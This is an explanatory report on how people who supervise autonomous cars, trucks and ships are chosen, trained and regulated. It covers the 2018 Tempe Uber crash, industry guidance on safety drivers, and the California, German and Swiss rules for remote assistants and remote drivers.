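# Training, procedures and incident reporting for people who supervise autonomous vehicles and ships

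## What do the people who supervise autonomous vehicles and ships do?

Autonomous vehicles and ships drive or navigate themselves only in the conditions their developers planned for, and people handle the rest. Some of these people sit in a test car and watch the road. Others work in an office, in a few cases on another continent, where they answer a robotaxi's requests for advice, drive a car over a video link or stand a ship's watch from shore. All of them are supervisors in the broad sense that they watch an automated machine, advise it or take over from it.

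Most of the vocabulary comes from two 2026 rulebooks. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), contains the regulations under which companies may test on the state's public roads. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, covers cargo ships. The code is voluntary for now, and the organization invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026.

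In the California rules, an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. This task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Every ADS has operating limits, such as certain roads or times of day, which engineers call its operational design domain. When the system fails or leaves those limits, the person or the software has to move the vehicle to a safer state, which is called the fallback. On the road, that state is a stable stop, called the "minimal risk condition".

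### The safety driver

A safety driver, which California calls an "autonomous vehicle test driver", sits behind the wheel of a test vehicle. The shift starts with a document check, because the vehicle must carry the driver's own permit on paper. In a heavy truck, the usual limits on a trucker's working hours apply even if the software does all the driving. After the check, the driver mostly watches. The driver has the same view as any motorist, can take the wheel and pedals at any moment, and must be able to perform the fallback "immediately". That wording does not make the duty depend on a warning. Test software can misjudge a situation without detecting the error, so the driver may have to notice it first and then act in whatever time remains.

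The California DMV counts someone as the vehicle's "driver" only while that person has physical control. However, test drivers must obey traffic law in both manual and autonomous modes, unless safety requires otherwise. The company certifies that each test driver is competent and must show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

The same rules refer to situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It matters in all four roles. California accepts either situation awareness or active monitoring combined with the ability to take over at once. These are not equivalent, because a person can watch the road and still not realise that the van ahead is parked.

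### The remote assistant

A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, or tells it to bring itself to a stop. The assistant does not steer or brake the vehicle. The fullest descriptions of the job are in letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. These are the companies' own accounts, and some companies were much franker than others.

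Shifts vary a good deal. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour day or night shifts at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, with alternating four-day and three-day weeks. At May Mobility, a Michigan company that works with transit agencies, a shift lasts seven hours and 45 minutes. According to May Mobility's letter, assistants begin each shift with a questionnaire about whether they are rested and sober and with a manager's assessment, and they take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

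At the robotaxi company Waymo, assistants log in to a pool and wait for requests. When a vehicle's ADS sends one, software matches it with a free assistant certified for that type of request, who answers it and returns to the pool. A request may be about whether the cabin is clean or which way to go around an obstacle. Ryan McNamara, the head of operations, wrote in Waymo's letter that assistants answer the average request within seconds, and that in the vast majority of cases the ADS has resolved the question before the answer arrives. No assistant in the pool watches a particular car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. At the robotaxi company Zoox, "tacticians" do monitor the fleet, but they give guidance only on request.

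Remote assistants see only some of the vehicle's information. Zoox shows its tacticians what the ADS detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do next. Motional, another robotaxi developer, gives assistants access to the exterior cameras and sensors but not to the cabin. When a Motional car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends the assistant a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage. California requires that every assistant be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there.

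The companies argue that supervisors do not need fast reflexes, because the ADS keeps performing the driving task and avoids collisions by itself. If no answer comes, an Aurora truck pulls off the road. By this argument, latency is a minor concern. Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the supervisor's screen, or between a command and its arrival. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the letters and follow-up questions, adds worst cases of 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, and treats the variation as a danger. That seems exaggerated for advice to a stationary car, because half a second of network delay is short compared with the seconds a person needs to read the scene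 and reply, and the picture becomes outdated during both.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this finding, which casts doubt on the assurance from all seven companies that their cars will ignore bad advice. One case cannot show how often this happens. Knowing how often assistants intervene would help, but every company declined to give that figure.

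The assistant is not the vehicle's driver. When a California police officer sees a car break traffic law in autonomous mode, the notice of the violation goes to the manufacturer.

### The remote driver, and where advice ends

A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time from outside the driver's seat, while a remote assistant advises. The two roles can be hard to tell apart in practice, but the legal difference is large. California requires remote drivers to have a permit and a longer clean record, while assistants need only a valid licence and training.

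Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle does with the human's input. They divide driving software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a path, and acting through the controllers and actuators. Input at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, because the software still does the driving, while input that goes straight to the acting stage is remote driving. The distinction does not depend on the equipment the person uses. For example, an assistant could turn a steering wheel only to indicate that a dark patch ahead is a shadow the car may drive over, and the car would use the gesture as information about the patch.

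Tesla's letter describes a last resort that clearly counts as remote driving under this test. An operator takes direct control of a robotaxi that is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drives it at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road; by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Whether using this tool counts as driving depends on where in the software the prompt enters, which McNamara did not specify. The test is therefore weak as a legal tool, because an outsider cannot apply it without knowing the software's architecture. California's definition is based on what the person does, which is easier to observe.

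The same analysis shows how an assistant can cause harm without touching the controls. If an assistant marks an area as drivable although the software had detected an object there, the car may disregard the object and enter a situation outside its operating limits, where it no longer avoids collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues therefore say the assistant must keep watching in such cases. Waymo's assistants return to the pool once the car proceeds, and the company relies on the ADS to keep checking the advice against what it detects. The two positions conflict only when the advice takes the car beyond what its software can check, which is also when a car is most likely to need advice.

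A remote driver's shift has more in common with a safety driver's. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes a person who sits at a station with a display and a control unit and sees the road through cameras, with a delay. The remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates and changes gear, as an ordinary driver does. Some remote drivers take a car through an entire trip. Others wait until an ADS needs someone to take over, drive one stretch and then give the task back. Their shifts therefore include many handovers, which are transfers of control or responsibility between people or between a person and the automation.

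Hans and Walter argue that remote driving handles roadworks and accidents better than remote assistance, because a remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, whereas assistance can begin only after it has stopped. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and they overstate the difference for current robotaxis, since a Waymo car can send a request for assistance and keep driving. They are right, though, that there is a trade-off, because remote driving depends far more than assistance on a fast, stable connection. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about four metres at 30 mph, and a little over one metre at Tesla's 10 mph cap.

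While in control, the remote driver drives the vehicle, has to avoid collisions and cannot safely look away. Some systems share control with the driver, so automatic emergency braking can override the driver's input.

### The remote operator of a ship

Ships are supervised by qualified people called remote operators, who work in shifts called watches. They work in a remote operations centre (ROC), from which they can operate some or all of a ship's functions. The maritime rules do not have separate roles for advising and driving, so one operator may supervise a ship while it navigates itself and steer it an hour later.

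The International Maritime Organization wants operators to be fully familiar with the ship and the centre, and to have had enough time to build situation awareness, before they take charge. At the station, they must be able to tell whether the link to the ship is working properly, which systems they can control, which location has control, and whether the ship or the centre is outside the limits. They can override the autonomous navigation system, and the override must be simple, work independently of that system and take effect immediately. When control moves between stations or between ship and shore, only one location may have control at a time, and both must display which one has it.

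The Code requires that a person have "ample time" to understand the situation and assume control, but it gives no figure. It also requires operators to be prepared at all times to take over from the automation. These requirements are compatible in open water, where a ship's operator usually has more time to act than the supervisor of a car in traffic. They may conflict in a crowded strait, in which case the ship must be designed to alert the operator early.

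The clearest difference from road vehicles is in who is responsible. Every such ship has a human master, who is legally its captain, whatever the mode of operation. The master may work from the ROC, but must be on board if anyone else is. A ship may have several masters in turn during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time.

Some shared terms also have different meanings for road vehicles and ships. On the road, the operational design domain describes the limits of a driving system or one of its features. In the maritime code, it describes the limits of a single system or function, while the limits of the whole ship are called its operational envelope. One system can therefore leave its domain while the ship stays inside its envelope, which the code calls a degraded state. The ship enters a fallback state only when it cannot remain within the envelope. Designers define fallback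 states in advance. A ship may have several, and unlike California's minimal risk condition, a fallback state does not have to be a stop.

### Why the work is hard

People who monitor for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which is called vigilance decline. Norman Mackworth tested this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). He had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Vigilance decline threatens safety drivers most, because their automation may go a whole day without an error.

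Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the plant and take over in a crisis. But manual skill fades without practice, and a crisis requires more of it than normal operation does. Bainbridge also observed that an operator needs time to form a picture of the plant before controlling it well. Someone who has not been making the decisions has to rebuild that picture first, which later researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley's "Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems" (1995) describes the picture in three steps of perceiving, understanding and projecting. The maritime code now uses the same steps in its definition of situation awareness.

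These problems affect the roles differently. A Waymo assistant spends little time watching uneventful driving, but joins each situation without having seen what led to it. Remote drivers who drive all day keep their driving skill, while those who wait for emergencies may lose it. A ship's operator on a quiet watch faces all of these problems. Workload, the demand that a task places on limited attention and effort, can also jump from almost nothing to too much when several vehicles need help at once. Zoox tracks how busy its tacticians are and withdraws robotaxis from service if they get too busy.

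Employers have several remedies, each suited to a different part of the problem. They can select people who are able to read a street from a screen, and Waymo tests its applicants for spatial recognition and colour vision. Training counters fading skill if it is repeated; Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months. Procedures can protect the time a supervisor needs to regain an understanding of the situation, as the maritime rules for taking over a watch do. Employers usually address declining attention through crew arrangements, such as breaks or a second person watching. Reporting can reveal lapses that the other measures fail to prevent. Most lapses end without a crash, so an employer may never learn of them unless the person involved reports them. Aurora promises not to retaliate against assistants who report that they are too tired to work.

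## How are safety drivers in test vehicles chosen, trained and kept attentive?

Much of the guidance on safety drivers dates from the aftermath of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and a safety driver was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software and the driver were each doing in the last seconds before the crash.

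### The Tempe crash

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
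| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |
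| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The car therefore depended on its safety driver in an emergency, but it warned her only a fifth of a second before impact.

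The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of road where the crash happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers log events, but the tablet recorded no input from her in that period. The NTSB estimated that, even with a bend in the road delaying the first view of the pedestrian, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

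Uber had trained the driver for at least three weeks, in the classroom, on a closed track and on the road. The track exercises used motorised dummies to teach trainees to look out for jaywalkers. Trainees also learned to hold their hands just off the wheel and a foot just above the brake. She had completed this loop 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

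However, Uber had given her a job that two people used to do. Until the autumn of 2017, one person in each car watched the road and another logged events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this gave the driver more to do and removed a person who might have seen the hazard or reminded the driver to look up.

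Every Uber test car had a camera facing the driver, but managers seldom watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule through these checks. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in the Tempe crash.

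The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the habit of checking a system too little because it rarely fails. They also included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

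Visual Expert, a commentary site, calls this ranking very surprising, since the NTSB accepts that people are bad at monitoring automation. The criticism is fair about prevention, because Uber could have foreseen that some drivers would stop watching. But streaming a show for 39 minutes on public roads is more than a lapse of vigilance. The NTSB treats it both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency, two explanations that call for different remedies. A company can detect phone use on video and punish it, but punishment does little for a driver who is trying to pay attention and failing.

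### The industry's guidance

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to the engineering society SAE International, issued voluntary guidance on safety drivers eleven days before the NTSB adopted its report. The guidance (AVSC, 2019) covers everything from recruitment to periodic retesting. Much of it resembles what Uber already did, and it differs most in what happens after training.

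Candidates need three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations over the same period. They take a driving test and a drug test, and undergo a criminal background check. Interviews and questionnaires then assess what the consortium calls a safety mindset. The ideal candidate is interested in new technology but does not trust it naively, and expects it to fail during testing. These traits are sensible to look for, but the guidance cites no evidence that an interview can identify people who will stay alert hours into an uneventful shift.

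Training starts in a classroom and on a closed course, without automation. Trainees practise evasive manoeuvres, learn how long the vehicle takes to stop, and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. They then drive manually, under supervision, on the kinds of roads where the ADS will operate. After that, they must pass a written exam and a driving test before moving on to the ADS.

The second classroom stage covers the sensors and their weaknesses, so that drivers can adjust how much they trust the system as conditions change. A driver who knows that a sensor performs badly in heavy rain can take over before it fails. Back on the closed course, actors perform scripted movements around the vehicle while the trainee learns how the ADS normally behaves. Next comes fault-injection training, in which instructors confuse the system, disable a component or present a situation it cannot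 handle, and the trainee has to intervene. AVSC rules out fault injection on public roads. Simulators can replace the most dangerous exercises, but they do not reproduce the physical feel of driving. After another written test and a track assessment, the trainee goes onto public roads with an experienced colleague, in some cases first as a co-driver.

Before a trip, the crew and the support team work through checklists covering tyres, lights, sensors, and whether the crew is rested and sober. Someone also briefs the crew on every software change since their last test, the known limitations of the current version, the route and the weather. The briefing is more useful than the checks because a software update can invalidate what a driver has learned about how the system behaves. If the crew, vehicle or trip changes, they start the procedure again.

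On the road, AVSC bans personal phones for the driver, and for the co-driver too while the ADS is in control. It limits conversation to operating the vehicle safely. For early-stage testing, it recommends at least two people on board with clearly divided tasks, so that the driver does not have to watch the road and take notes at the same time. It also calls on companies to monitor and record the driver's state.

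After the trip, the crew tells the engineers about unplanned interventions and unfamiliar events, and the next crew's briefing covers the problems they report. Drivers later take new written tests on the current hardware and software and have their driving reassessed. In refresher courses, they return to the track to practise skills they seldom use on the road, such as evasive manoeuvres. A driver whose skills have slipped, or who has been away for a long time, gets remedial training. Companies should review the curriculum at least once a year.

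SAE International had published its own guidance, J3018, in 2015. In December 2020 it revised the document, adding the consortium's material and raising it from an information report to a recommended practice. Under J3018, companies should pair novices with experienced testers and report unexpected behaviour consistently, so that engineers can trace its cause. Engineers may adjust the software during a drive only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. According to *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, the standard also covers workload management and the choice of test routes.

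The post recommends J3018 as a minimum but criticizes it because it seems to rely on training to produce acceptable safety and contains little on measuring whether the driver actually reduces the risk. The Tempe crash supports this criticism, since Uber's driver had passed her tests and nobody was checking how she worked afterwards.

### California's rules for test drivers

The California DMV's 2026 rules require a safety driver to have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. The driver must also have gone ten years without a drink- or drug-driving conviction or a related licence suspension.

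The manufacturer certifies all this to the department for each driver, and gives the date the driver completed its training programme. It must also enrol the driver in the state's pull-notice scheme, which alerts employers to changes in a driving record, and immediately remove anyone who stops qualifying. Drivers who test heavy trucks must also be in a drug and alcohol testing programme.

The training programme must include behind-the-wheel instruction by an experienced driver on the capabilities and limitations of the ADS, and defensive driving lessons with practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Instruction must also match the driver's experience with that type of system and the system's technical maturity. The manufacturer sends the department a course outline and reports material changes within ten business days.

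The maturity requirement is the least obvious of these. It seems to mean that novices should not supervise immature software, which may behave unpredictably. Mature software is also hard to supervise because its errors are rare, so the driver has to stay alert for longer between them, as AVSC points out. A company that assigned its newest drivers to its most mature software could claim to have followed the rule while giving them the job where it is harder to stay attentive. Training that matched the software's maturity would probably stress recovery skills early in a test programme and attention later.

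The test-driver sections of California's regulations set no minimum training hours or pass mark, and they do not require a driver-facing camera, regular breaks for drivers of ordinary cars, or a second person in the vehicle. Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018, which the Tempe crash strongly influenced, required a company that wanted to test above 25 mph to put a second person in the front seat or give its single driver enhanced training. The state's testing permit was voluntary, but by the time of the NTSB's report all six companies testing there had one, and all used two people.

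### Measures against inattention

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it combined several of these measures. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Two people rode in every car. Each could spend at most four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. Previously, drivers could drive for up to ten hours, with a compulsory break after four and a half. The NTSB wrote that the second person and the live monitoring "begin" to address the deficiencies in oversight. The NTSB had no figures on whether drivers' attention improved, and because Uber made all the changes at once, it would have been impossible to tell which one caused any improvement.

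If "several seconds" means three, a live camera alert would have sounded in the Tempe vehicle about three seconds before impact, leaving the driver barely enough time to look up, understand the scene and brake. It would also have sounded each of the seven times the driver looked away from the road for three seconds or more in the last three minutes, and during the 26.5-second look away a lap earlier. The main benefit of live alerts is therefore that a supervisor learns of a bad habit before it coincides with a hazard. Recording alone did not achieve this at Uber, which is why AVSC wants either real-time warnings or regular review of the data.

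A camera that tracks a driver's gaze can't show what the driver expects to happen. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, after which the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its path. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. Trained safety drivers may do better, since a briefing is much less than a three-week course. But the result is a strong reason not to treat a good gaze score as proof that someone is ready to intervene.

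The evidence on shift limits is weaker. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the software. It admits that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers, and refers companies to existing federal limits, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for truckers carrying cargo. Regulators wrote those limits for people who are actively flying or driving. Mackworth's results on vigilance decline suggest that two hours may be too long for pure monitoring, but his subjects watched a dial, and a road offers far more to look at, so the right interval is still a guess.

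There is even less evidence for rotating drivers. Neither AVSC nor the NTSB offers data comparing crews that rotate with crews that do not. Uber's four-hour cap applied only to time in the driver's seat, so two qualified people could work a longer shift by changing places. Rotation may help because it breaks up the monitoring without stopping the test, but someone who moves to the passenger seat to act as a second monitor is not resting.

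The NTSB and Pennsylvania rely most on putting a second person in the vehicle. However, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews on a simulated flight task were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to flag. Adding a second person does not help much if both people trust the same system. The experiment did not measure whether a companion deters misconduct, but a driver would find it hard to watch television for 39 minutes beside a colleague who is also supposed to be watching the road. The second person probably does more to prevent misconduct, and the distraction of taking notes, than to prevent complacency.

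### Test drivers in 2026

Companies still put safety drivers in cars that are not ready to drive without one, and they need more of these drivers when they expand. Recent reporting concerns the drivers' safety more than their attention. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes workplace injury records that TechCrunch obtained from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, mostly from sudden braking and swerving. One Waymo driver took 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (Estrada, 2026) adds that injuries rose significantly as companies, Waymo in particular, expanded to new cities and drove more test miles. Without the number of drivers or miles, nobody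 can tell from these records whether the job has become more dangerous per hour.

Some of the injuries result from how the job is set up. In one case, a fast-turning steering wheel caught a Waymo driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. AVSC wants monitoring systems to check that drivers keep their hands on or near the wheel, because that position saves time in a takeover. It also puts their hands at risk of injury if the software turns the wheel suddenly.

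Hard braking involves a similar trade-off. Zoox drivers said in July 2026 that their modified Toyota Highlanders still braked too hard when the system detected something that was not there. Uber had suppressed this kind of braking in 2018, which left emergencies to the driver. After the crash Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. At higher speeds a company has to accept either some false hard braking, which jolts the driver, or some failures to brake.

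Tesla's practice is harder to establish. When the company opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, the safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals. A monitor seated there would not meet California's definition of a test driver. Richman also mentions a former Tesla employee who describes the testing in Texas as dangerous, with collisions, too little oversight and software that was not ready. These are one person's allegations, but the NTSB found a very similar lack of oversight at Uber.

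### Can training make passive watching reliable?

A more basic objection is that no amount of training will help, because people cannot do this job reliably. Visual Expert argues that monitoring a highly automated vehicle, even for fairly short sessions, reduces vigilance, slows responses and makes collisions more likely. The NTSB largely agrees, concluding from research on industrial control, air traffic control and aviation that "humans are very poor at this task". It adds that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so each improvement in the software makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

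This is a convincing argument against relying on training alone. A course can usefully teach a driver what the ADS tends to get wrong and how to recover from a skid, but it cannot supply the frequent events that keep a person alert, which a good ADS removes by design.

Uber's safety drivers were probably catching some of the software's errors. They told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, whom the software was not designed to expect. Yet of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, apart from the Tempe crash, only two involved the test car hitting something. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The crash list does not show how many errors the drivers caught or how many ended without a crash by luck.

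Companies could compare video of the driver with the software's log to count how often the software made a dangerous error and the driver reacted late or not at all. Neither the AVSC guidance nor California's sections on test drivers require that figure. Until a company has it, it is safer to assume that its drivers will miss some failures and that the car needs other protection when they do. When Uber returned to the road after the Tempe crash, it left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Volvo had simulated the crash with that system active and no response from the driver, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In these simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

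## How are remote assistants and remote drivers of road vehicles trained?

Until recently, American companies mostly decided for themselves how to train remote assistants and remote drivers. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving*, a one-year project that began in February 2026, noted at the outset that no standards governed the training, response times or numbers of remote staff. Many state laws did not mention these workers, and the rest required only a valid driving licence. California adopted more detailed rules for driverless testing in April 2026.

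### What California requires

California regulates remote drivers (section 227.38) and remote assistants (section 227.40) separately, but their training requirements are almost identical. Everyone starts with foundational training on the automated driving system, the software tools for the job, and how to escalate a problem to someone better placed to solve it. The company must assess what trainees have learned. It then trains each person for specific types of driving task or request, and may certify them only for those types. For example, if a company treats blocked lanes and police hand signals as separate types of request, an assistant qualified only for blocked lanes needs more training before answering requests about hand signals.

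The company also keeps an up-to-date list of tasks and requests, with the people it has certified for each. After a crash, an investigator could use the list to check whether an assistant was certified for the request, but only if the company also recorded who answered it. Neither section requires that record.

The two sections differ mainly in whom a company may choose.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
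|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | None |
| Driving licence | Valid for the vehicle type and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | Same limits as for a safety driver | No requirement |
| Alerts to the employer about changes in the record | Required | No requirement |
| Fatigue | Company describes the risk and how it will reduce it | No requirement |
| Heavy trucks | Federal skill standards for commercial drivers, limits on working hours, drug and alcohol testing | No requirement |

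Most of these differences make sense if remote assistants never drive. The one about fatigue is harder to justify, because a tired assistant, like a tired driver, can misread a scene, especially late in one of Aurora's 12-hour shifts.

Neither section sets minimum training hours, a pass mark or a date for retesting, and section 227.38 does not require a state test of remote driving for the remote driver's permit. The company writes the course, marks the assessments and issues the certificates. The California DMV learns about the training mostly from documents. It receives a revised course outline within ten business days of any material change, and a description of the company's safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, which must cover how the company trains its remote staff and what information they get from the vehicle. Remote staff must be able to follow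 instructions from police and firefighters at a scene, but the required training topics do not include talking to them.

### Industry and British guidance

The companies' own consortium published guidance four months later, on 25 August. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance. According to its public abstract, it is meant to help companies develop these processes and to standardise how they describe their remote assistance programmes, so that the public trusts them more. The abstract contains no course hours, pass marks or retraining intervals. By devoting a whole document to assistants' qualifications, the consortium seems to accept that their performance matters, whatever its members say about who is driving.

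In Britain, the main guidance document is BSI Flex 1887 (2024), from the British Standards Institution. Shi and colleagues compare its terms with those of SAE J3016, the engineering society's standard definitions for automated driving. BSI Flex 1887 uses "remote operation" as the general term and places the remote driver outside the vehicle. Under J3016, remote drivers can also be inside it if they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls. An engineer who steers a shuttle with a handheld controller from a passenger seat is therefore a remote driver only under J3016, and a training rule based on one definition would miss people covered by the other. Shi and colleagues warn that such inconsistent terms complicate education and training.

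Remote drivers who handle whole trips need a different course from those who take over only when an automated driving system gets stuck. Both groups need practice with delayed video, but drivers who take over partway must also learn to take control in a situation that has already gone wrong.

### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

Germany has much more detailed rules for remote drivers than California does. They are in a federal transport ministry ordinance, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), which has been in force since 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. Until the end of 2026, companies can also operate under older individual exemptions.

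A remote driver in Germany must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's registered keeper and be physically in the country. The driver must also have held a European Economic Area or Swiss licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break. Drivers must meet the health standards for people who carry passengers, with extra requirements for hearing and for reading the screen, and have no more than three points on the national register of driving offences.

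The training must cover eleven topics, including the causes of latency and how to compensate for it, faults in the video link, taking over and returning control, workload, situation awareness, and cybersickness, the nausea that screen images can cause. Trainees must also practise in the traffic, light and weather they will meet on the job. These requirements match the difficulties of remote driving more closely than California's three topics do. Trainees also learn to take the perspective of passengers and other road users, which is a sensible addition because remote drivers work from an office and bear none of the physical risk.

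However, the ordinance does not require a final exam, so taking part in the course is legally enough. The keeper must regularly check how reliably each driver performs, by accompanying or recording drives or by using a simulator, and must retrain drivers after technical or operational changes. *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, a report published by Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, recommends theoretical and practical exams conducted by someone who did not teach the course, followed by refresher training and regular driving in a real vehicle. It also recommends limiting the permit to five years. The outside examiner is probably the most useful of these proposals, because in both Germany and California the company that needs more remote drivers also decides whether a trainee is ready.

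The ordinance also limits latency. The delay from the camera to the driver's screen and the delay from the driver's controls to the vehicle may add up to no more than 0.2 seconds. If they exceed that, the driver has to slow down until the vehicle travels no further during the longer delay than it would have travelled in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

new speed = original speed × 0.2 ÷ total delay in seconds

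A remote driver travelling at 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h when the delay is 0.25 seconds. The station shows the current delay and the stopping distance, but the driver has to slow down without endangering the traffic behind, a skill that ordinary driving lessons do not teach.

German law regulates remote assistance separately from remote driving. Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg (2026), a state inspectorate's collection of regulations, reproduces the definition of a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres for an autonomous vehicle or deactivate it. The remote-driving ordinance does not change the law on technical supervisors, so a person who does both jobs comes under two sets of rules.

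Switzerland sets the same personal requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), an ordinance on automated driving in force since 1 March 2025, requires an operator to supervise every driverless vehicle in service. Operators confirm or replace the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, and they must work in Switzerland. Anyone who drives the vehicle manually, on board or remotely, legally becomes its driver for that time. Operators and manual drivers must complete the manufacturer's training and be fit to drive, sober and licensed for that category of vehicle. The manufacturer issues the training certificate and decides what further training they need.

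The ordinance does not specify a standard course. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, Sauvain interviewed Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, who led a study of remote operation for the Swiss federal roads office. They recommend mandatory certification for each level of involvement, from monitoring through assistance to remote driving. Trainees would practise handling simulated connection failures, false obstacle alarms and departures from the operating limits. They would later take refresher courses and recertify.

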